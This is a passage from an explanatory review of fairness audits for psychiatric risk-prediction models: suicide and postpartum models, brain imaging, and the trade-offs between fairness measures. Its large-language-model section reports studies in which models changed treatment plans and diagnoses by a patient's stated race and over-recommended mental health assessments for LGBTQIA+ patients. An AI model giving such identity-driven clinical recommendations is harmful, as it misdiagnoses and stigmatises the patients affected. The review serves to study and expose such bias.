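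An earlier Chicago study that also predicted scores on the Edinburgh scale reached the opposite conclusion. Wong and colleagues report that their best model had an AUC of 0.67 overall but lower AUCs for Black and Latina women than for White women, even though Black and Latina women made up most of the sample. Both results can be true because a model can be poor at ranking Black women by risk but still score them so high that it misses few cases among them.

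In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) tested a model that a New York health system was about to start using to predict diagnoses of postpartum depression. The researchers took the diagnoses from codes and clinicians' notes. They tested the model on deliveries at the academic medical center where it was built and in a wider research network. The figures below compare non-White with White patients at a threshold of 30% predicted risk.

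| | Medical center, 2019 | Medical center, 2020 | Research network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 8,007 | 9,623 | 37,673 |
| Difference in sensitivity | −5.6 points | +0.5 points | −6.8 points |
| Flag rate, as a ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Rate of recorded depression, as a ratio | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

Sensitivity was nearly equal, and all three differences fall within Liu and colleagues' 10-point fairness margin. Yet in 2019 the model flagged about 29% of White patients and 12% of non-White patients, as calculated from the ratio and difference they report. Flag rates closely followed recorded diagnosis rates. Where clinicians had diagnosed non-White patients half as often as White patients, the model flagged them less than half as often. Where recorded diagnosis rates were equal, flag rates were roughly equal too.

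Whether the model treated non-White patients fairly depends on the accuracy of the medical center's records. If these patients had half as much postpartum depression as White patients, the model was working correctly. If clinicians had failed to diagnose many of them, the model would have missed the same women, and the near-equal sensitivity would not be reassuring, because sensitivity is calculated only from diagnosed patients. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The Los Angeles data make it hard to dismiss, because minority patients there screened positive more often than White patients but were less likely to have received psychiatric medication before delivery. Those data come from a different hospital in a different city, so they are a reason to suspect underdiagnosis at the medical center but don't prove it.

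### Treatment outcome in psychosis

*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) predicted how patients would respond to antipsychotic drugs, using data from two clinical trials. One trial had 594 people with established schizophrenia, and the other had 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. The models used 91 items that both trials collected at the start, including symptom ratings, two cognitive tests, education and employment. One outcome was remission at three months, meaning that symptoms were mild enough to meet a standard definition.

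| Balanced accuracy for remission | Established schizophrenia | First episode |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| Women | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| White | 69.5% | Not tested |
| Non-White | 66.7% | Not tested |

Coutts and colleagues report that in the schizophrenia trial the sex gap is significant (P = 0.000003) and the ethnic gap just misses significance (P = 0.06). These P values deserve little weight because they come from comparing 100 repeated splits of the same patients, which in effect treats the trial as much larger than it was. A rough calculation that counts each patient once gives 95% intervals of about −2 to 17 points for the sex gap and −6 to 11 points for the ethnic gap. Men may well get better predictions, especially since the smaller trial found a gap in the same direction, but neither trial establishes this. The schizophrenia trial also doesn't rule out a sizable ethnic gap.

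The models also predicted symptom severity at three months. The correlation between predicted and actual severity was slightly higher for White patients (0.40) than for non-White patients (0.37). In the schizophrenia trial, the correlation was 0.64 for one sex and 0.40 for the other, but the article's text and table are inconsistent about which sex had the higher correlation.

Coutts and colleagues suggest that the shortage of women may explain the sex gap, since more than 70% of the schizophrenia sample was male. Women may also have responded better to treatment than the models predicted. The researchers couldn't compare ethnic groups in the first-episode trial because it was 95.7% White. In the other trial, they had to combine Black, Asian and all other patients into one group of 210.

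The gaps in accuracy between drugs were larger than any of these. In the first-episode trial, balanced accuracy was 75.0% for patients on haloperidol and 53.5%, close to chance, for patients on quetiapine. Each drug group had only about 60 people, so these figures are also imprecise. Still, if prescribing differs between ethnic groups, as it may in ordinary care, a gap in accuracy between drugs could lead to one between ethnic groups.

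### Brain imaging

Researchers hope that brain scans will one day help diagnose mental disorders or choose treatments. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, tested an early step toward that goal. They used scans of people at rest to measure how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together, then used these measurements to predict scores on tests and questionnaires. One dataset had 948 adults aged 22 to 37, and the other had 5,351 children aged 9 to 11. Most participants in both were White Americans.

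To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues paired each African American participant with a White participant who was similar in age, sex, head movement in the scanner and the score itself. They measured accuracy in each group with

accuracy = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the scores)

Accuracy is scored so that a perfect model gets 1 and one that does no better than guessing the average gets about 0. Among adults, accuracy was significantly higher for White participants on 42 of 51 measures and for African American participants on none. Among children, it was higher for White participants on 20 of 36 measures and for African American participants on 5, one of which was anxious and depressed feelings.

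The models could hardly predict most of the measures for anyone, so the counts are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. Only 6 of the 51 adult measures and 10 of the 36 child measures met the researchers' standard for being predictable. White participants had the advantage on 5 of those 6 adult measures and 4 of those 10 child measures, and African American participants had it on 1 of the child measures. For children, the evidence of a racial gap in usable predictions is fairly modest. The predictable measures were mostly cognitive skills, such as vocabulary and working memory, and none of these results test how well a model predicts a diagnosis.

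The direction of the errors may matter more for psychiatry. Compared with White children, African American children tended to get predictions that were too high for aggression, rule-breaking, social problems and physical complaints. If such a model were used in a clinic, it could make Black children look more troubled than they are. A correlation would not reveal this, because it stays the same when every prediction in a group is too high by the same amount. On 13 of the adult measures, Li and colleagues reached inconsistent conclusions about which group had more accurate predictions when they switched from squared error to correlation.

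Having too few Black participants in the training data may explain part of the gap. When Li and colleagues retrained the models on African American children only, accuracy for those children improved. But the models still did better for White children on 18 of 36 measures, compared with 25 when the training data were all White. This suggests that more balanced samples would help but would not close the gap.

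Tejavibulya, Rolison and colleagues (2022) note in *Predicting the future of neuroimaging predictive models in mental health* that imaging samples also exclude many of the most severely ill people, because participants must be able to consent, pay attention and lie still in a scanner. The researchers argue that a model's failure in a new group is not always a defect. If brain connections differ by sex or age, for instance, separate models may be more accurate than one. That is reasonable where the groups differ in biology, but a separate model for each racial group would be much harder to justify.

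### Large language models

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text. People now ask them for diagnoses and treatment plans. They don't usually give a probability for a defined event, so auditors can't calculate sensitivity or AUC in the ordinary way. Instead, researchers write a case, change only the patient's stated race, and compare the answers. This is a good way to show that race caused a change, but researchers can't tell which answer was right unless the case has a correct answer.

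In a 2025 npj Digital Medicine study, researchers led by Cedars-Sinai gave four language models hypothetical psychiatric cases. Some versions stated that the patient was African American, some only implied it, for example through a name, and some gave no indication of race. Diagnoses stayed relatively consistent, but treatment plans often changed. Two models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case stated the patient's race, and included it when the case did not. Another suggested guardianship, in which someone else takes over a person's legal decisions, when a depression case stated the patient's race. In anxiety cases, one model put more emphasis on reducing alcohol use only when the case identified the patient as African American or used a common African American name.

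These differences are serious, but the study used ten cases, according to TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*. Language models can also answer the same question differently when asked again. The study is therefore good evidence that such differences occur, but a poor basis for estimating how often.

McCalla, Li and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (September 2026). They wrote 1,152 short cases and gave each to ten language models, using a setting that keeps random variation low. Half of the cases described unmistakable anorexia nervosa, and the rest were vague enough to fit several diagnoses. Each case opened with the patient's race, gender, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The clinical text was identical within each matched pair.

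In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia practically every time, whoever the patient was. In the vague ones, race made an enormous difference:

| Stated race or ethnicity | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |

Asian patients received the anorexia diagnosis most often, at 46.4%. All ten models gave Black patients more depression diagnoses than White patients overall. The Cedars-Sinai researchers may have found diagnoses to be stable because their cases were fairly clear, so race had little influence on the models' choices.

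Black patients received depression diagnoses more often than White patients overall, but the gap reversed among men. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, so White men must have received one in about half of theirs. When McCalla and colleagues analyzed race and gender together, the odds of the diagnosis were only about half as high for Black men as for White men. The excess among Black patients therefore comes entirely from women, and at least three-quarters of Black women must have received the diagnosis.

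A count of exactly zero from ten different models is surprising, and someone should check it independently, which is possible because the cases are public. The vague cases also have no correct answer. In one that McCalla and colleagues print, the patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, is withdrawn, and denies any preoccupation with food. Depression seems a sensible diagnosis there, and if it is right, the models failed the White women. The study does show that a patient's description can decide the diagnosis when the symptoms are vague.

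The models only partly reproduced the known biases of clinicians. Clinicians stereotype anorexia patients as thin, affluent White girls. The models did diagnose anorexia more often in richer patients, but they diagnosed it less often in women than in men, so an auditor can't assume that a language model will repeat clinicians' biases.

The ten models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. McCalla and colleagues chose models that the public and low-budget clinics were likely to use, and left out the GPT-5 family because they had built their software around the previous generation. All ten were much weaker than the strongest models available when the study appeared, so readers can't infer from the percentages how the newest models behave.

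A patient's sexual orientation or gender identity can also change a model's recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as the cases warranted. Such recommendations treat a patient's identity as a symptom, even if an unnecessary assessment may seem harmless.

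Other tests have found no gap. Cedars-Sinai reported in January 2025 that AI virtual therapists used much the same tone with simulated patients regardless of race, gender, age or income, across more than 400 conversations. Cedars-Sinai has licensed the software to a company in which it owns stock. Tone is also a narrow measure, since a therapist can give worse advice in an equally warm voice. Outside psychiatry, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* systematically reviews 11 studies of racial and ethnic bias, with mixed results. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented groups in one study, but its diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race in another.

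Testing one patient at a time can also miss a problem that appears only across many patients. For *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), researchers had four language models simulate mental health patients who varied in race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The models rarely produced a clinically impossible patient, but the 28,800 responses together did not match the pattern of mental illness in any real population. Simulated patients are therefore a risky substitute for real ones in an audit.

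### Common patterns and missing groups

In the health records and surveys, sensitivity tended to be higher in groups with more recorded depression, whether the groups were defined by sex, income or nationality. This makes the choice of outcome especially important in psychiatry, where diagnoses can't be checked with a blood test. A model may flag minority patients more often if it predicts questionnaire scores, but rarely if it predicts diagnoses.

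Most of these studies provide little evidence about any one minority group. Liu and colleagues and Coutts and colleagues compared White patients with all other patients combined. Li and colleagues compared only Black and White participants, although the children's dataset had enough Hispanic participants for a separate analysis. American Indian and Alaska Native people are almost absent from these studies. None of the 19,430 patients in Los Angeles identified as either, and Li and colleagues note that open imaging datasets contain too few Native Americans to test a model properly.

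Evidence on young people is also limited. Participants in NHANES and the UK Biobank were mostly between 40 and 80. Dang and colleagues found the lowest sensitivity in people under 20, but had too few of them to be sure the difference was real. The studies that focused on young people covered narrow groups, such as French students and American children at risk of maltreatment.

Nearly all of the people in these studies lived in the United States or Europe. Wong and colleagues mention a model of postpartum depression from Japan that was about as accurate as their own, but its developers did not check it for bias. Racial categories from an American hospital would be of little use in Japan, so an audit there would have to start by working out which groups the Japanese health system is likely to overlook.

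## Why does performance differ between groups?

A model can work worse for one group because the group's recorded outcomes are wrong more often, its patients' records are sparse, or the training data included too few of its cases. The group may also differ from the population the model was built on, or the available predictors may separate its cases from its non-cases less well. There is good evidence of wrong outcomes and sparse records in psychiatric data, but nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the racial gaps in suicide prediction. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Exacerbate Racial Health Disparities* (2021) lists Coley and colleagues' hypotheses about their results: barriers to care, clinicians' bias, and suicides misclassified as accidents or the reverse.

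### Label bias in death records

Label bias is systematic error in recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*, give the example of cancer screening. Communities that screen more people record more cancer, so a model trained on recorded cancer would direct even more screening to them.

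Suicide records have a similar weakness. Medical examiners and coroners need strong evidence to call a death a suicide, such as a note or a psychiatric history, and without it they may rule the intent undetermined. Rockett, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification*, compared 105,946 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had ruled either suicide or undetermined. (The figures for notes come from a separate set of fewer than 20 states.)

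| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled suicide | 80,235 | 5,707 | 6,276 |
| Ruled undetermined | 10,962 | 1,856 | 910 |
| Undetermined, as a share of both | 12% | 25% | 13% |
| Suicides with a psychiatric condition on the death certificate | 7.0% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Suicides with a note | 31% | 18% | 21% |

The odds that a death was ruled undetermined were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for White people, after adjustment for age, sex, education, psychiatric documentation and method. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* shows that the difference remained in 2018, with 3.5 undetermined deaths per 100,000 Black people and 2.2 per 100,000 White people.

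Undetermined deaths alone can't explain much of the gap between Black and White suicide rates, though Rockett and colleagues conclude that data problems as a whole might. Nobody knows how many undetermined deaths are suicides, and they accept that the share may differ by race. But if every one were a suicide, the annual rate would rise from 5.3 to about 7.0 per 100,000 for Black people and from 13.5 to about 15.3 for White people, which leaves the difference as wide as before.

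Their conclusion therefore depends on suicides recorded elsewhere, probably as drug overdoses. In Scientific American's *Suicides among Black People May Be Vastly Undercounted*, Nora Volkow, director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, estimates that 15% of overdose deaths labeled undetermined are suicides. The magazine calculates that this would raise the Black suicide rate from 7.5 to 12.5 per 100,000. But the 15% is an expert's guess, and the magazine did not adjust White deaths in the same way.

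### Label bias in diagnoses and codes

Black patients in the United States receive more schizophrenia diagnoses and fewer mood disorder diagnoses than White patients. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* analyzed 1,155 visits to doctors' offices between 2010 and 2015 and found that Black patients made 24% of the visits for schizophrenia and 26% of those for unspecified psychosis, although about 13% of the US population is Black. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* suggests that clinicians may apply different diagnostic thresholds and attribute some patients' bipolar symptoms to schizophrenia.

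The higher rate of schizophrenia diagnosis among Black patients is well established, but it is unclear how much of it is due to misdiagnosis, because a real difference in illness would look the same in the records. National surveys find few racial differences in bipolar disorder, but they include too few cases to rule one out. If many of the schizophrenia diagnoses are wrong, a model trained to predict them will give Black patients scores that are too high, and an audit will count each misdiagnosed patient the model flags as a correct prediction.

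The most direct evidence of label bias concerns young people in emergency departments. In *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* (Edgcomb, Olde Loohuis and colleagues, 2024), trained reviewers read the notes from 2,702 mental health visits in Southern California and found suicidal or self-injurious thoughts or behavior in 1,286. Clinicians had often recorded neither a matching diagnostic code nor a matching reason for the visit, and this happened more often with Black and Hispanic youths. Across all races, the codes and reasons together identified only 59% of such visits by children aged 6 to 9.

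Edgcomb and colleagues tested how well structured data could recognize these visits, which is a different task from predicting future ones. With codes, reasons for the visit and demographics, the AUC was 0.86 for Black and Hispanic youths and 0.90 for White youths. Adding medications, other diagnoses, involuntary detention and similar items raised the AUC to 0.97–0.98 in all three groups. The size of the original gap is uncertain because the sample included only 266 Black youths. The reviewers also relied on clinicians' notes, so they couldn't find suicidal thoughts that nobody had asked about.

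Label bias can also vary by sex. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, a smaller study, found that diagnostic codes identified 75% of girls' suicide-related visits but 63% of boys'.

### How missing outcomes distort an audit

Suppose a health system applies a model to two groups of 100,000 patients each, and 200 people in each group have the event it predicts. The records include all 200 events in Group A but only 150 in Group B. Most of the missing events happened to people the model had not flagged, because sparse records make it harder both to flag a patient and to classify a death. These numbers are invented, but the missing quarter is about the share of Black suicides that would be missing from Rockett's data if every undetermined death were a suicide.

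| | Group A | Group B, all events | Group B, recorded events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| Events among unflagged patients | 100 | 120 | 75 |
| Total events | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Events the model predicts | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Predicted events ÷ total events | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An auditor who sees only the recorded events finds no gap in sensitivity, although the true gap is 10 percentage points. The model also seems to overestimate Group B's risk by a third, although its probabilities are right on average. If the health system lowers Group B's scores in response, the model will miss even more people in that group.

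If the records instead lacked a quarter of Group B's flagged events and a quarter of its unflagged events, the auditor would count 60 flagged events out of 150 and correctly calculate sensitivity as 40%, but calibration would still look wrong.

Retraining the model can hide the problem completely. A new model trained on these records, with race among its predictors, would predict 150 events in Group B. This would match the recorded number, so the model would pass a calibration test while underestimating the group's true risk by a quarter.

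### The cost algorithm, and what an auditor can check

One example from outside psychiatry is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that it predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need. Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs that year, so the algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its scores with recorded costs.

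At the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Black patients had medical costs $1,801 lower per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, apparently because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

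They could detect the bias because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, such as blood sugar. A psychiatric auditor needs another source of data that doesn't depend on the outcome field. For self-harm, clinicians can read a sample of charts from each group, as Edgcomb's team did, including charts with no self-harm code. For schizophrenia or depression, an independent interviewer can use a standard set of questions to diagnose a sample of patients.

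The simplest check for deaths is to repeat the audit with undetermined deaths counted as suicides and see whether the result changes. Local records may also help. Haroz and colleagues took their data on suicide deaths from the White Mountain Apache Tribe's own surveillance system, though they say they could still have undercounted them.

Investigators' written accounts of deaths are another possible source of data on suicide. *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* (2022) finds that the phrases most predictive of suicide differ by race, and suggests that race-specific data could reduce misclassification. But these accounts have the same weakness as the death certificates. Scientific American reports that accounts of Black people's deaths contain less information, and Mezuk, Kalesnikava and colleagues (2021) warn in *Not discussed*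 that such texts may be a biased source on suicide risk.

### Thin records

A missed diagnosis adds nothing to a patient's score, which can greatly lower the predicted risk. Haroz and colleagues report that in the Mental Health Research Network's primary care model for suicide attempts, a depression diagnosis in the past five years has a weight of 1.72, which multiplies the predicted odds of an attempt by about 5.6 (e^1.72). A patient whose predicted risk would be 1% with the diagnosis would have a predicted risk of about 0.2% without it, if the rest of the record were the same.

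Black and Hispanic adults have fewer opportunities to get a mental health diagnosis. In *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use*, Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee (2023) analyzed a national survey of 426,008 adults. The adjusted odds of using any mental health service in the past year were 0.39 times as high for Black adults, and 0.45 times as high for Hispanic adults, as for White adults.

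Rockett and colleagues describe a study of adults in Tennessee's Medicaid program, which is meant to give low-income patients equal financial access to care. Among those whose deaths were suicides or possible suicides, 51% of White people and 29% of Black people had used a prescribed antidepressant in their last year. Suicide models commonly use antidepressant prescriptions as predictors. Some of the Black patients may have received talk therapy instead, which would be recorded differently.

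These studies show that records are sparser, but not that sparse records caused the gaps Coley and colleagues found. Everyone in that study had already reached an outpatient mental health clinic, so a complete lack of access can't explain the gaps, though shorter histories could. An auditor can test this by comparing patients with similar numbers of past visits. If sparse records are responsible, most of the racial gap should disappear in this comparison, and sensitivity should be low among patients with few visits in every group. Kitchen's Maryland results, in which sparse records seemed to matter more than race, fit this pattern.

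Thin records may also help explain why models perform so poorly for patients with no recorded race. Psychiatric News gives three reasons for a blank race field: the patient came too rarely, did not identify with any of the options, or was never asked. Patients who rarely come also have little data in their records for a model to use.

### Too few cases to learn from

A logistic regression is fitted by finding the weights that work best across all the visits combined. In Coley's training data, White patients made about 1,070 of the visits before a suicide, Black patients 30, and American Indian and Alaska Native patients 10. LASSO keeps a predictor only if it improves the overall fit enough to outweigh the penalty on its weight, and a predictor that matters only to a small group rarely does. Coley told the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute that this is why current methods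 favor accuracy in the largest group, White patients.

Models can be expected on statistical grounds to perform worse for groups with little training data, but the evidence that this causes the racial gaps in psychiatry is limited. In Li's brain-imaging study, training on African American children improved predictions for them but didn't close the gap. The network's primary care model ranked risk well at the Indian Health Service facility, even though American Indian and Alaska Native patients made only 1.1% of the visits in its validation data. A model can apparently perform well for a group with a small share of the training data if the main predictors work in much the same way across groups.

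A model may perform worse for a group because it was trained on too few of that group's cases. Developers can test this by retraining the model with more and more of them. If accuracy for the group keeps rising, too few cases were part of the problem. Developers also need enough of the group's cases in the test data to detect the change. Shortreed and colleagues found that their suicide models' performance varied by race, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped and some were very wide.

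### A model moved to a new population

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Haroz and colleagues point out that suicide in American Indian and Alaska Native populations is more concentrated among younger people than in the United States as a whole. A model whose age weights come from other populations may therefore score young adults too low. At the facility they studied, patients who attempted or died by suicide were 30 years old on average at their first visit in the data, compared with 40.5 for everyone else. Only 11% of the facility's patients had private insurance, while privately insured patients made 84% of the visits in the network's validation data.

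The importance of the predictors also changed. Age was the most important predictor when Vanderbilt built its model but ranked twelfth at the facility, and body mass index fell from third to 810th. These drops may be exaggerated, because Haroz and colleagues measured importance differently from the original developers. Some changes also reflect missing data. The facility had no answers to individual PHQ-9 questions, so the network's model could not use the question about suicidal thoughts.

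If a new population has more or fewer events than the model predicts, calibration will be poor but the AUC may change little, and recalibration can fix the probabilities. This is roughly what happened to the network's model. If the predictors relate to the outcome differently, the AUC falls too, and recalibration can't fix that because it keeps patients in essentially the same order. Vanderbilt's model still ranked patients poorly after the adjustment.

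The Indian Health Service results show that dataset shift between health systems is real. It is a poor explanation for Coley's results, because that team trained and tested its models on random halves of the same visits. (Shift can also happen within one health system as time passes.)

### Predictors that separate cases less well

The available predictors may distinguish cases from non-cases better in one group than in another, even when records are complete, outcome labels are correct and training data is plentiful. Groups may differ, for example, in how they express distress or how willing they are to disclose it, so the cause need not be biological.

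Answers about suicidal thoughts probably predict risk differently for Black and White patients. Bommersbach and colleagues found that Black adults were less likely than White adults to report such thoughts. Among those who did report them, the adjusted odds of an attempt in the same year were 1.65 times as high for Black adults. A model that gives the answer the same weight for everyone could therefore underestimate the risk of Black patients who say yes. Coley's random forest could in principle have learned this difference, but its data included few Black cases.

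More worryingly, some people may deny having suicidal thoughts and then attempt suicide. The survey can't show how often this happens because it asked about attempts only if a person had reported suicidal thoughts or a plan. Edgcomb and colleagues cite research in which Black preadolescents reported suicidal thoughts less often than other children with similar histories of attempts, so this may happen at least in that age group.

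In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied how the link between depression and language differs by race. Gupta reports in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that features of language that usually accompany depression seem to be absent from Black people's posts. If so, a model that relies on those features would not improve much from training on more posts by Black people. Models that use diagnoses and prescriptions might not have this problem.

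If the predictors are weaker for one group, its AUC in an audit would remain lower than other groups' after the other causes have been dealt with. The comparison should be with other groups rather than the whole population, because Shortreed and colleagues expect the AUC within any one group to be slightly lower than the overall AUC. A model that uses race gets some of its overall accuracy from ranking one group above another. No study of suicide prediction has yet combined checked outcomes, full records and enough cases in each racial group to show that the predictors are weaker for one of them.

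## Which measure of fairness should an audit use?

The right measure depends on what happens to patients after the model flags them. If a flag leads to an offer of help, an audit should look first at sensitivity, because the patients who lose out are the ones the model misses. If a flag can lead to coercion, the audit should look first at false alarms. A health system has to choose which measures to prioritize, because no realistic model can be equal on all of them when base rates differ between groups.

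### Five criteria and their advocates

In the formulas below, the false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom the model flags, which equals 1 minus specificity. P(flag ∣ event, A) is the probability that the model flags a person in Group A who has the event.

| Criterion | Formula | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | P(flag ∣ A) = P(flag ∣ B) | Each group's share of whatever follows a flag |
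| Equal sensitivity | P(flag ∣ event, A) = P(flag ∣ event, B) | People who will have the event, from more frequent misses in one group |
| Equalized odds | Equal sensitivity, and P(flag ∣ no event, A) = P(flag ∣ no event, B) | The same people, and also those who will not have the event, from extra false alarms |
| Equal PPV | P(event ∣ flag, A) = P(event ∣ flag, B) | The meaning of a flag |
| Calibration within groups | P(event ∣ score s, A) = P(event ∣ score s, B) = s | The meaning of every score |

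Much of the argument over these criteria began outside medicine, with COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica called it biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the score's PPV was equal for both groups, and other critics of ProPublica said the score was calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct.

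Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal sensitivity, which they called "equal opportunity," in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Fewer people defend equal flagging rates in risk prediction. Chouldechova thinks they suit hiring or college admissions but are hard to justify for a score like COMPAS. They are also hard to justify in psychiatry, because if one group attempts suicide at twice the rate of another, flagging both at the same rate ignores the difference in need.

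Auditors still use the criterion. Josselyn and colleagues divided one group's flagging rate by another's and treated a ratio below 0.80 as unfair. They did the same with sensitivity and called the result an "equalized odds ratio," although it leaves out false positives. The names of fairness measures are unreliable in this field, so it is worth checking the formula.

### Why no model can satisfy them all

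Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't have the event gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Now suppose a model has a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 2% in both of two groups, but the event is twice as common in Group A. (These numbers are invented.)

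| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Base rate | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Events | 400 | 200 |
| Events caught | 200 | 100 |
| False flags | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| PPV | 2% | 2% |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 4.9% |

Sensitivity and PPV are equal across the two groups here, so the false positive rates must differ. Among patients who will not have the event, the model flags twice the share in Group A that it flags in Group B. The health system could equalize the false positive rates at 9.8% by flagging more of Group B's patients, but if sensitivity stayed at 50%, Group B's PPV would fall to about 1%. If the health system instead held PPV at 2% and the false positive rate at 4.9% in both groups, the model could catch only 25% of Group A's events.

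Chouldechova used the same equation to prove that this conflict exists. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score with equal PPV for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

Psychiatric base rates differ enough between groups for the conflict between fairness measures to matter. If the Mental Health Research Network's model for suicide attempts kept its overall sensitivity (43.7%) and PPV (5.4%) in every group, then with the base rates that Shortreed and colleagues recorded after specialty visits, its false positive rate would be 6.2% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, 5.5% for White patients and 4.0% for Black patients. An auditor would find a gap by comparing false positive rates, but not by comparing PPV or sensitivity.

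Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They asked for three things: calibration within groups, the same average score in each group for people who have the event, and the same average score in each group for people who don't. Let y be the first of those averages and x the second. In a calibrated group, the average score over everyone equals the base rate, so

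p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x is 0 and y is 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. A clinician who estimates risk by judgment faces the same conflict, because these results hold however the scores are produced.

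Some audits report similar results across groups on every measure they check. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* studied people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, and found that error rates, AUC and calibration were comparable between Black and White patients. Given the theorem, the two groups probably had similar recorded base rates, or "comparable" includes moderate differences.

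### Gaps that come from the mix of patients

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria but don't guarantee it. In the next invented example, the two groups have the same number of events, and a score of 4% means a 4% risk in both. The threshold is 2%, so the model flags only the patients in the top row.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 4% risk | 4,000 | 1,000 |
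| Patients with a 1% risk | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Patients with a 0.1% risk | 91,000 | 81,000 |
| Events | 301 | 301 |
| Events caught | 160 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 13% |
| PPV | 4% | 4% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The sensitivity gap is 40 percentage points, even though the health system treats everyone with the same score alike and every score is right on average. The gap arises because more of Group B's events happen to people at moderate risk, just below the threshold. The AUC gap is small here, but it also comes entirely from the mix of patients.

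How a health system treats patients near the decision threshold shows whether it holds two groups to the same standard. But sensitivity and the false positive rate also depend on how many patients in each group are far from the threshold. A group may therefore have a higher false positive rate because someone set a lower threshold for it, or only because its base rate is higher. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality.

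In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine six simplified ways in which groups can differ. In some, the groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk whatever their group. In others, their risk also depends on their group. Even with unlimited data, the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups in any of the six. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even when the data represent the population well.

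They recommend adding a second, weighted comparison to the usual one. The auditor reweights the whole population until it matches one group on some chosen variable, then checks whether a gap remains. An auditor can also reweight one group to match another. In the example above, each of Group A's 4% patients could count as a quarter of a patient, each 1% patient as 3.6, and each 0.1% patient as about 0.9. Group A would then have Group B's mix of scores, and its sensitivity would fall to 13%, the same as Group B's, so the difference in mix accounts for the whole gap.

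A bad model can produce that result, because matching on the score tests only whether a given score means the same thing in both groups. Perhaps Group B has 18,000 patients scored at 1% only because their records contain little information, and fuller records would show that some are at 4% and the rest near zero. The scores would be calibrated either way. Pfohl and colleagues warn that poorly fitted models can pass such tests. They add that if the data leave out some patients in a biased way, auditors can't trust either comparison without assumptions about how the bias arose.

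### Judging a model by its net benefit

A different approach starts from the consequences of a flag. Suppose a correct flag brings a benefit B and a false one does harm H. Flagging a patient whose true risk is s is worthwhile if s × B is greater than (1 − s) × H, so the best threshold is

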